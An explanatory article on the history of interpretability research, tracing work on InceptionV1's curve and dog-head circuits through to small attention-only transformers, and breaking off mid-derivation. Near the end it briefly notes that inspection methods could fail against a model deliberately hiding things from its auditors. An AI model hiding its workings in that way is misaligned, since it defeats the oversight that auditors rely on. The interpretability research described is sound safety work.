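# The turn from trained vision models to small toy transformers in interpretability research

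## The models, the people and the terms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks, using their internal numbers to work out what computation they perform. Engineers choose a network's layout, its training data and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the computation by hand, a network may work very well without its makers knowing how.

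From about 2017 to 2021, a small group around Chris Olah, a Canadian machine-learning researcher, tried to reverse engineer InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. In December 2021, Olah and new colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company he had co-founded that year, published their first work on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The models they studied had two layers or fewer, lacked most of the usual components, and were too limited for practical use. In 2022 they turned to even smaller models.

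### From pixels to a label

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a collection of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. InceptionV1 uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

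a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The multipliers w are the weights. Training sets them, along with the constant b (the bias), and afterwards they stay fixed. The output a is the neuron's activation, which changes with every input. If a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without this non-linear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

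A convolutional network applies the same small patch of weights at every position in an image, so a neuron that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes InceptionV1 layer by layer, under the name GoogLeNet. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. The first layer slides 7 × 7 patches of weights across the image two pixels at a time and produces a 112 × 112 grid with 64 numbers at each position, one per neuron. Deeper in the network, the grid shrinks and the list of numbers at each position grows, to 28 × 28 with 256 numbers, then 14 × 14 with 512, and finally 7 × 7 with 1,024. The network averages each of these numbers over the whole grid, which discards position. A last layer of weights turns the averages into 1,000 scores, one for each category, such as Siberian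 husky or Eskimo dog. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the label.

The model has 22 layers with weights, and the parameter counts in Szegedy and colleagues' layer table add up to about 6.8 million. Distill, the online journal that published most of the research on the model's internals, reported around 10,000 unique neurons, counting each neuron once no matter how many positions it occupies. That is a lot to study by hand, though a patient team could imagine finishing.

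### From tokens to the next token

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation between languages. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 use a simplified variant that only predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that variant in the terms that interpretability researchers now use.

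First the model looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. This step is the embedding, and the vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Then comes a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward network). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back:

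x ← x + attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

The stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far. After the last block, a weight matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models of Elhage and colleagues), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, and they are the only parts that move information from one position to another. From the stream at each position a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to and including that one, by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Softmax turns these scores into proportions, the head averages the value vectors in those proportions, and a final matrix puts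 the average into a form that the head can add to the stream. In the compact notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A model needs attention, for example, to make a verb agree with a noun several words back. In models slightly larger than those in their paper, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model produce the right pronoun or verb form.

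The MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It applies one matrix of weights to the stream at a single position, then a non-linear function, then a second matrix:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The numbers in the middle, after the non-linear function, are the activations of the transformer's neurons, which are neurons in the same sense as those of an image classifier.

How much of a transformer sits in each kind of layer? This is simple to count. With h heads, each head normally works with vectors of length d/h. Its query matrix then has d × d/h weights, and the query matrices of all h heads together have d². The same goes for the keys, the values and the output matrices, so attention has 4d² weights. In the MLP layer the usual inner width is 4d, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) notes. The first matrix has d × 4d weights and the second has 4d × d, which makes 8d².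 The MLP share of the block is therefore

8d² / (4d² + 8d²) = 2/3

Vaswani and colleagues used d = 512, eight heads of 64 dimensions and an inner width of 2,048. That gives 4 × 512² = 1,048,576 attention weights and 2 × 512 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 MLP weights, twice as many. The MLP biases add only 2,560 parameters.

The two-thirds figure does not hold for the decoder of a translation model, the half that writes the output text. The table of parameters in *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) includes a second attention layer there, so the attention and feed-forward parts have 8d² parameters each. GPT-style models have no such second layer, and *Attention Is Not All You Need* (2025) likewise puts the larger share of a standard block's parameters in the feed-forward part. The two-thirds figure also leaves out the embedding and unembedding, which can be a large part of a small model.

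Anthropic's first paper mostly studied attention-only transformers, which lack two thirds of the weights of a standard transformer block. They also lack neurons, which the researchers had spent years studying in InceptionV1.

### Features, circuits and how to test them

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear in a photograph. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. More generally, the network represents a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If neurons A and B both become more active in response to a floppy ear, then 0.6A + 0.8B might track floppy ears better than either neuron alone.

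A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 responds to cars. It has positive weights from wheel features at the bottom of its patch of the image and from window features at the top. These features and weights form a car-detecting circuit, which someone who knows what the earlier neurons represent can identify from the weights.

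Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make a network harder to interpret. The standard example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether a shared visual property could explain this and found none. The weights are harder to interpret too, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. As an explanation, Olah and colleagues proposed superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

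Researchers often test a claim about what part of a network does by ablation, which means removing or replacing that part and seeing what changes. The crudest version sets the part's output to zero. Suppose someone believes that a certain attention head carries information about whether the subject is plural forward to the verb. They zero the head's output, run the model on the same sentences, and measure how much worse its predictions get. If the belief is right, the model should get worse at verb agreement while most of its other predictions stay about as good.

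The last term is universality, the hypothesis that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues thought it was likely true but called their own evidence "anecdotal". They noted that if universality holds strongly, researchers can build a catalogue of features that applies to many models, but if it mostly fails, they would do better to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society. Research on very small models depends even more on universality, because a mechanism found in a small model has to recur in a network with many more layers and with kinds of parts that the small one lacks.

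### Production models and toy models

A production model is a model trained to do a real task well rather than to be studied. InceptionV1 is one, even if a particular copy never ran in a product. Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google, built it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it set a new record. They limited most of their models to about 1.5 billion multiplications and additions per image so that the design would be practical to use and not end up "a purely academic curiosity".

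The InceptionV1 design was more than five years old when *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, and Distill was calling it a "classic vision model", so the later turn to toy transformers was not a turn away from the best available systems. The people who studied InceptionV1 took a finished model that others had designed to classify images well, and they had to accept whatever was inside it.

A transformer can be a toy in two ways. One is to have a simplified architecture. Elhage and colleagues used at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, and they described leaving out the MLP layers as "a very dramatic simplification". They also left biases and layer normalisation (a step that rescales the stream) out of their equations, but they considered those changes superficial. The models were trained on real text, and one learned that a token beginning the word "Knesset" may follow an earlier mention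 of Israel.

A model can also be a toy because its training data is artificial. For the 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's researchers generated the inputs themselves, so they knew in advance exactly which features they should find. A model trained on artificial data can still have a full architecture, such as a transformer with its MLP layers intact that is trained only on sums. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is not a toy in either sense, because it has all the standard parts and was trained on ordinary web text.

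The difference matters because the two kinds of toy can mislead in different ways. A mechanism found in a simplified architecture may turn out to be unimportant in a full model because the missing parts do the same job better. Artificial data may contain structure that the experimenters put in and that real text does not have.

### People and publications, 2017 to 2022

Olah started at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015. He co-founded Distill in 2017, moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI with Olah and runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the decision to turn to language came with the company's founding. He dates the field's vision era from 2014 to 2020 and the first mathematical and software groundwork for interpreting language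 models to 2021.

Distill had stopped publishing by then, and the new team put its papers on its own site, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Dates from December 2021 onwards are those given on that site.

| Date | Publication | Subject | Olah's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | *Feature Visualization* | Generating images that strongly activate a chosen neuron | Google Brain |
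| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Combining such images with estimates of which neurons matter for a label | Google Brain |
| March 2019 | *Activation Atlases* | Maps of what a whole layer represents | OpenAI |
| March 2020 | *Zoom In* | Features, circuits and universality; first article in Distill's Circuits series, which ran to April 2021 | OpenAI |
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Attention-only transformers of up to two layers | Anthropic |
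| March 2022 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | One type of attention head, in small and large models | Anthropic |
| June 2022 | *Softmax Linear Units* | A change to the MLP layer meant to make neurons easier to interpret | Anthropic |
| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Superposition in very small synthetic models | Anthropic |

Most of the team changed between *Zoom In* and the 2021 paper, so the table does not show one team changing its mind about model size. *Zoom In* has six authors, all then at OpenAI, and the 2021 paper has 25. Olah is the only person on both lists, though the later paper's acknowledgements include Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, two of the other five. The subject changed from images to text, and the network from convolutional to transformer, at about the same time as the employer and most of the team. Any comparison between the two periods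 has to account for these changes as well as the change in model size.

The new team also worked on large models. Elhage and colleagues reverse engineer small models in the paper, but they mention in their notes on who did what that experiments on large models had informed the framework.

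## InceptionV1: years spent on one trained image classifier

### Why this network

Distill's Circuits series, which opened in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, proposed to go through InceptionV1 one neuron at a time, working out what each neuron responds to and how it connects to the others. By then Olah had been using the network for more than two years. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article about ways to display what happens inside an image classifier, he and his co-authors said they demonstrated their ideas on this model because "its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". They did not know why the neurons seemed this way, but they were looking into it and hoped the answer would yield principles for designing interpretable models.

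The researchers picked InceptionV1 partly because it was easy to read. As with the toy transformers of 2021, they chose something on which their methods had a good chance of working, but they had more control over the transformers. A researcher who builds a two-layer transformer can leave out the MLP layers because nobody knows how to interpret them yet, while researchers studying InceptionV1 could only choose where in the network to start.

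The researchers started with an easy part of InceptionV1, a family of ten neurons that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the best-known work in the series, openly explains this choice. A program can draw any number of artificial curves, which makes experiments simple. The neurons are also only a few layers from the input, so a patient reader can trace every connection back to the pixels. Finally, a curve is a modest step up from an edge, and nearly everyone agreed that the first layer of an image classifier contains edge detectors. The researchers hoped that a sceptic would either accept curve detectors too or say exactly where the disagreement began.

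If people choose a network for its readable neurons and then find readable neurons in it, they learn little about networks in general. In his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) noted that networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely not to learn readable features. He listed when such features form as an open question.

In the same slides Olah compared the task to reading a program that has variables called is_curve, is_wheel and is_car, with question marks where the code for each should be. He planned to understand all the neurons correctly first, then the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight is a number between two neurons, and it can't be interpreted without knowing what both neurons respond to. In the first layer one end of every weight is a pixel colour, which is why researchers had often looked at first-layer weights and seldom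 at any others.

In the 2018 article, Olah and his co-authors had used matrix factorisation to merge neurons that were active together into a handful of groups, because even a few hundred neurons were too many to show a user at once. The groups applied to only one image and had to be computed again for each new one. In the Circuits series, the researchers gave up this kind of summary and treated single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious study.

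### Is it really a curve detector?

The ten curve neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b for short. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation.

In 2020 the claim that a neuron detects curves was controversial. Many researchers thought that image classifiers relied mainly on texture, and that people who reported meaningful neurons had misread them. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that some neurons do detect curves, four of which concern what the neurons respond to. They offered the arguments, none of which is specific to curves, as a general toolkit for testing claims about neurons.

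One of these is feature visualization, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximize one neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, the result is always a curve, even when the researchers reward the program for producing varied images. Because the program added everything in the picture to excite the neuron, the picture is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate, unlike a collection of photographs that happen to excite it.

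Photographs are still necessary because an extreme image may not show what the neuron typically does. Nick Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each had activated neuron 3b:379. When he and his colleagues compared his labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly. Strong activations corresponded to curves, and strongly negative values (before the ReLU) to curves facing the wrong way.

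Neuron 3b:379 activates positively in only about 11% of cases, and most of those activations are weak. Strong activations are too rare to show up on an ordinary frequency plot. As a result, most of the images that Cammarata would call curves seem to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. Cammarata and his co-authors attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. They left out the standard measure of how many curves the neuron misses because labelling errors would have dominated it.

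They used a different measure, which weights each activation level by both its size and its frequency. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases contributes 0.5, the same as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The authors argue that much of the remainder comes from faint curves that Cammarata missed, because after hundreds of images he was seeing afterimages and could not tell subtle curves from illusions. To find the missed curves, they visualized which neurons in the previous layer had made 3b:379 fire. This argument is slightly circular, because it relies on the network's own earlier curve detectors to decide whether an image contained a curve.

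Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem. The researchers varied orientation and radius systematically and recorded activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average. Colour, brightness and filling made little difference. When they drew angles and gradually rounded them off, activation rose as the shape came closer to a curve. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since changes in orientation or radius that a person could barely see could move the activation by several standard deviations.

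In the remaining behavioural test, the researchers studied the family together. As they rotated an image that excited one curve neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the next neuron became active. Together the ten neurons covered the full circle of orientations, though unevenly, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. Cammarata and colleagues pointed to neurons they called double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps.

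### How the network builds a curve

The other three arguments come from the weights. Someone who knows what the neurons in two neighbouring layers respond to can check whether the weights between them make sense.

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. Tiny ones appear in the third convolutional layer, larger "early" curve detectors in the next layer, mixed3a, and full curve detectors in mixed3b. An early detector connects to a full detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The full detector is therefore excited when early detectors respond to correctly oriented pieces of curve along that arc. When the two respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

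These negative weights would explain why early detectors respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, while full detectors don't. Cammarata and colleagues call these weak responses echoes. Suppose a curve facing the wrong way produces an echo of 0.2 in the early detector for the right orientation and a response of 1 in the early detector for the opposite orientation. With weights of +1 and −1, the sum is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

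The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector. Olah and colleagues call this property equivariance, and it saves a great deal of work, because a person who understands the circuit for one orientation largely understands it for the others. The weights shown are slightly simplified. The real connection passes through a narrow intermediate step, but the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them.

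The neurons that take input from the curve detectors are also what a person would expect, such as detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. In the next layer, 4a, the distinction between shapes and objects starts to become less clear. Photographs show that neuron 4a:406 responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, though it first looks like a curve detector with confusing extra responses at two other angles.

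The most demanding of the seven arguments required building the circuit without training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version using the algorithm they believed they had found. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but a short program could specify them because so many of its parts are rotated copies of one another.

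The researchers then showed the same drawn curves to both sets of neurons. The hand-written neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. They handled colour and texture less well because they lacked the extra connections the trained network uses for these. The experiment is good evidence that the researchers had found the main algorithm, because a mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. It is weaker evidence that they had found everything, and Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights in the trained detectors.

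Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit further into the network, across four layers, that detects dog heads. InceptionV1 has to tell about a hundred breeds of dog apart, and it has many neurons for parts of dogs. In this circuit, one set of neurons responds to dog heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, and both excite later neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The researchers were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, rather than a cruder network that detected eyes, snout and fur in any arrangement.

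In his slides, Olah reports an ablation that supports this account. When the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals.

### How much they catalogued, and the labour it took

In his 2020 talk, Olah said the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well" and had covered about 80% of early vision (the first five layers).

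Early vision has 1,056 neurons, and 80% of that is about 845. If the 80% figure and the overall figure use the same standard, about 2,150 of the understood neurons are in later layers, which have nearly 9,000 neurons. So the group understood around a quarter of the neurons outside early vision, the easiest part of the network. In the later layers, the network builds detectors for objects such as dogs and cars and forms its final classification.

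The neurons counted as "understood" also received very different amounts of attention. Some got an article of their own and others a few minutes. Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months, and by the end they thought a complete investigation would fill a book. The family's ten neurons are a thousandth of the network. At one month for every ten neurons, studying all of InceptionV1 would take one person 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

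Cammarata and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that not every neuron needs such deep study. A feature visualization and a few photographs take seconds to look at and usually reveal a neuron's main function, and the group had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance. This is fair, and orientation families also reduce the work, since ten neurons that do the same thing at different angles need only one explanation. But a glance suggested that 4a:406 was a muddled curve detector, and a glance doesn't reveal rare secondary responses. The labour the project needed depends on the standard of understanding, which Olah acknowledged was unsettled. He wrote that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged his audience to understand one fully. He named InceptionV1 as the obvious target, given the effort already invested, and asked how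 anyone would even formalise the goal.

His slides also list the problem of scaling the method to very large models. One candidate approach was to find larger units of organisation, so that researchers could study a hierarchy of parts instead of each neuron. The other was to study only how a new network differed from one that people already understood. He did not list working on a smaller model as an approach.

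### Where the neurons stop being readable

The main technical obstacle was the polysemantic neuron. Researchers can still describe a neuron such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and car fronts, but the weights between such neurons are hard to interpret. Suppose that two neurons have five meanings each and the weight between them is 0.7. That one weight applies to all 25 pairings of meanings. The network may need a positive weight for only one pairing, such as a car front as evidence for some kind of vehicle, while the effect on the other 24 is an accident that other weights cancel out. Or it may need the weight for six of them. A weight of 0.7 is consistent with both explanations. With a third layer of such neurons, each chain of two weights covers 125 possible combinations of meanings.

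The car circuit suggests that such neurons can arise even when a network has learned to separate two things, so they may not be just a flaw of training. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars from their windows and wheels and responds to nothing else. Olah and colleagues followed its connections into the next layer, expecting another car detector, but found the car feature spread across a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

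Their explanation was that representing cars in neurons that also detect dogs lets the network use fewer neurons. Photographs rarely contain a car and a dog of the relevant kind in the same place, so the pattern across several neurons is usually enough for a later layer to distinguish them. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are nearly so. If the explanation is right, superposition is useful to the network, and better training will not remove it. Superposition also means that even a researcher who has traced the car circuit perfectly as far as mixed4c can't follow it into the next layer.

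Olah and colleagues suggested dealing with polysemantic neurons either by "unfolding" a trained network into a larger one in which each neuron had a single meaning, or by training networks that never developed such neurons. In 2020 they had neither solution. In his slides, Olah also raised the concern that studying neurons one at a time might miss some features entirely, because each forms only a small part of many neurons. A catalogue of neurons would then omit those features without any sign that they were missing.

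### Whether one network can stand for many

Years of work on one old image classifier are easier to justify if the results apply to other networks. Olah and colleagues made this point by comparing the research to biology. Scientists can study "the cell" because cells in different species have largely the same parts. If the anatomy of each species were unrelated to that of others, anatomists would have little reason to look beyond humans and a few domestic animals. Without a similar overlap between networks, called universality, researchers would be confined to a handful of important models and have to "hope they stop changing every year".

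In 2020, the group's evidence concerned two kinds of low-level feature, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and probably helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The group had found both kinds in InceptionV1 and in three other well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects, and in ordinary convolutional networks that they trained from scratch.

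Olah and colleagues also described what would count as more than anecdotal evidence. Other researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also be correlated, because fur and dogs' bodies occur together. A proper test would establish what a feature is in one network, find the same feature in many others, and then check that the weights between several such features have the same structure each time. Nobody had done this, and even the simpler claim that features recur across networks was untested for higher layers. Olah and colleagues left open whether the recurrence of low-level features was "the exception or the rule".

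All of these comparisons are between full-sized networks trained on real photographs, whereas research on toy models needs comparisons between a large network and a simplified one. Evidence that curve detectors form in both AlexNet and InceptionV1 is no reason to expect a two-layer transformer and a language model with dozens of layers to contain the same mechanisms.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the evidence for curve detectors to transformers that process an image as a grid of patches, which shows that curve detectors do not depend on a convolutional design. The researchers drew synthetic images with a curve of a chosen angle and curvature in each patch. They then plotted how strongly each curve-detecting feature responded at each angle, using the same kind of circular plot that Cammarata and colleagues had introduced for InceptionV1.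 This evidence covers only one low-level feature, and the plots describe its behaviour without showing that the weights behind it match those in InceptionV1.

### Later work on the same neurons

Olah's worry about invisible features turned out to apply to the curve family. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers had recently used them to get interpretable features out of language models. Gorton's autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as inputs, depending on the layer, so they could separate features that share neurons.

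Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations where Cammarata and colleagues had found gaps. The network detected those curves with combinations of neurons, which a search through single neurons could not find. The list of curve detectors had therefore been incomplete, even though the curve neurons were probably the most thoroughly studied in any artificial network.

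Gorton also looked at one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder split this neuron mainly into three features: a curve in one orientation, a curve in the other, and a leftover double curve. If the double curve was an artefact, it should shrink when an autoencoder is trained with stronger pressure to keep few features active. Gorton trained two more autoencoders this way, and the double curve feature became weaker while the two single curve features became stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron holds two features in superposition.

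Olah's group had been unable to categorise one neuron in an earlier layer. Gorton's autoencoders separated it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrasts and edge-like patterns. Gorton calls the paper a "very early report" and presents chosen examples without measuring how often the method succeeds. The autoencoders covered only one branch in each of the two deepest of the five layers. The paper shows that studying neurons one at a time had missed real features, but not how many, and it does not cover the later layers where the car feature is mixed with dogs.

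A second re-examination, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), questions whether it is useful to ask how many curve detectors there are. The team, which includes Cammarata and is mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the curve neurons all read from a single continuous structure. They call it a curve manifold, meaning a smooth shape in the space of a layer's activations. Orientation is a natural candidate for a manifold because it varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn.

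A simplified case shows how ten neurons can come out of one loop. Suppose that the network represents a curve of orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, which needs only two dimensions. A neuron that prefers orientation φ can take a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weights cos φ and sin φ, and subtract a threshold:

a = max(0, cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ − 0.8) = max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.8)

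This neuron fires only when the curve lies within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten such neurons, spaced 36 degrees apart, cover the circle. As the curve rotates, each neuron's response falls to zero while a neighbour's rises, much as Cammarata and colleagues saw when they rotated images. The network could have one neuron more or fewer and still represent the same thing. Fel and colleagues report a structure richer than a plain circle, with additional components that vary faster as the orientation changes.

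On this view, the 2020 findings about behaviour still hold. The neurons respond to curves at a range of orientations, and the weights between layers do what the researchers said. But it casts doubt on the first claim of *Zoom In*, that the basic unit of a network is a feature that corresponds to a direction. An autoencoder designed to find single directions has to split a continuous loop into pieces, and the number of pieces may depend on the autoencoder's settings as much as on the network. Fel and colleagues therefore built autoencoder-like tools to find blocks of directions. Each block is either active or inactive as a whole, and its internal coordinates can vary. They found that most of the concepts these tools recovered in DINOv3, a newer image model, had between two and four dimensions.

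Fel and colleagues first ran the tools on artificial data to check that they could recover such shapes. They generated circles, spheres and other known shapes, summed a few at a time, and measured how much of each shape's variance the tools could reconstruct. The block-based tools scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where 0.99 was the best possible, and a standard sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. This scoring requires knowing the true shapes in advance, which no one does for the curve neurons of InceptionV1.

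## Attention-only transformers of one and two layers, 2021

### Why language models, and why such small ones

By 2021, the largest circuit that Olah and his collaborators had carefully understood (presumably the curve circuit in InceptionV1) had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah gave both figures that year in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, and agreed that this gap was the main drawback of studying circuits.

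Olah's new company, Anthropic, had 17 employees at the time and worked on the safety of the largest models. He told 80,000 Hours that large models were probably the greatest source of risk from AI in the foreseeable future, and that they differed in kind from small ones. The largest language models sometimes answered questions incorrectly even when they demonstrably had the right answer. Nobody could observe this problem in small models, which could barely produce coherent text. He estimated that safety researchers who had to wait for other people's models worked one to three years behind the state of the art. In a 2021 call for research proposals published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Olah described the goal as reverse engineering trained networks so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

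These reasons for studying language models are also reasons to avoid toy ones, since a two-layer transformer can't show the behaviour that worried Olah. Elhage and colleagues chose small models for reasons of method. They wrote that, given the size and complexity of modern language models, they had found it most fruitful to begin with the simplest possible ones and work up. Olah had already defended a similar choice within InceptionV1. He said in the interview that small pieces of a network gave researchers an "epistemic foundation", because they could establish objectively what a small enough piece did. The drawback was a long struggle to get from the pieces to the whole.

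Elhage and colleagues had two further reasons for removing the MLP layers. Attention heads had no counterpart in InceptionV1 and were easier to analyse in isolation, and the team had had "much less success" with MLP layers. This was surprising because MLP neurons should be fairly readable. Their non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which should make it more likely that each feature gets its own neuron, and a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In practice, the team struggled to form hypotheses about them. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

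Neel Nanda, one of the paper's main contributors, gave much the same account on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. He said that the point of the paper was to understand attention, and that "MLPs are really hard".

### The large models behind the paper

The team used the toy models to demonstrate a framework it had developed over a year of conversations and experiments, some of them on large models. According to the contribution notes in Elhage and colleagues, Catherine Olsson characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads, and Nelson Elhage found evidence of neurons that delete information from the residual stream. Elhage also built Garcon, software that gives researchers access to the activations and parameters of models of any size. He then made the attention-only models for the article, and Olah and Nanda analysed them, relying heavily on the earlier experiments. Anthropic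 describes the framework on the index page of its research site as "demonstrated by reverse engineering small toy models" and lists Garcon, its tooling for large models, in the same month.

The forum post *Transformer Circuits* announced the paper and praised it as the most exciting progress in interpretability since the work on InceptionV1. A member of the team replied that a second paper, about larger models, was in progress. The team had also recorded informal talks for colleagues elsewhere. *Transformer Circuit Videos*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, warned that the thinking in these talks was rough and might contain errors.

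It is less certain that the induction head, the paper's best-known discovery, was first found in a toy model. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that the team found it in two-layer attention-only models and then learned it mattered in larger ones. But he joined Anthropic after Olah had discovered induction heads, and said he couldn't really speak to that part of the history.

### No layers: a table of word pairs

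The simplest transformer has no layers at all. It looks up a vector for the current token and converts that vector directly into scores for the next token. Write t for the current token, as a list of about 50,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. With E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix, the scores are

scores = U E t

A transformer with no attention layers can't move information between positions, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. At best, it can approximate bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another in the training text. After "Barack", for example, it should give "Obama" a high score.

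A full table of bigrams for 50,000 tokens has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. In the paper's typical models the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the embedding matrix E and the unembedding matrix U have 38.4 million weights each, or 76.8 million together. The model can only approximate the table because it has to represent it through these 768 dimensions.

The 768 numbers in the middle have no obvious individual meanings, and one could rotate the whole space, adjusting E and U to match, without changing any prediction. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the two matrices together and interpret the product, whose two ends are meaningful because they are tokens. Nanda told AXRP that he treats the middle as heavily compressed and looks for paths between things a person can read, such as input tokens, attention patterns and output scores. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked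 whether this throws away something important, since a matrix that passes through a narrow middle is a very special kind. Nanda said he didn't really know, but guessed that what was lost was mostly noise. He conceded that his reasoning would fail against a model that was deliberately hiding something from its auditors.

### One layer: a sum of paths

Now add one attention layer. A head has four weight matrices: Q for queries, K for keys, V for values and O for the output. (Earlier, in the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, Q, K and V stood for the vectors themselves.) Let aᵢⱼ be the proportion of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j. Before the attention layer, the residual stream at position j is E tⱼ. The head turns this into a value, averages the values in the proportions aᵢⱼ, and applies O. After the layer, the stream at position i is

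E tᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ O V E tⱼ

The unembedding U multiplies this sum, and since multiplication distributes over addition, it multiplies each part separately:

scoresᵢ = U E tᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (U O V E) tⱼ

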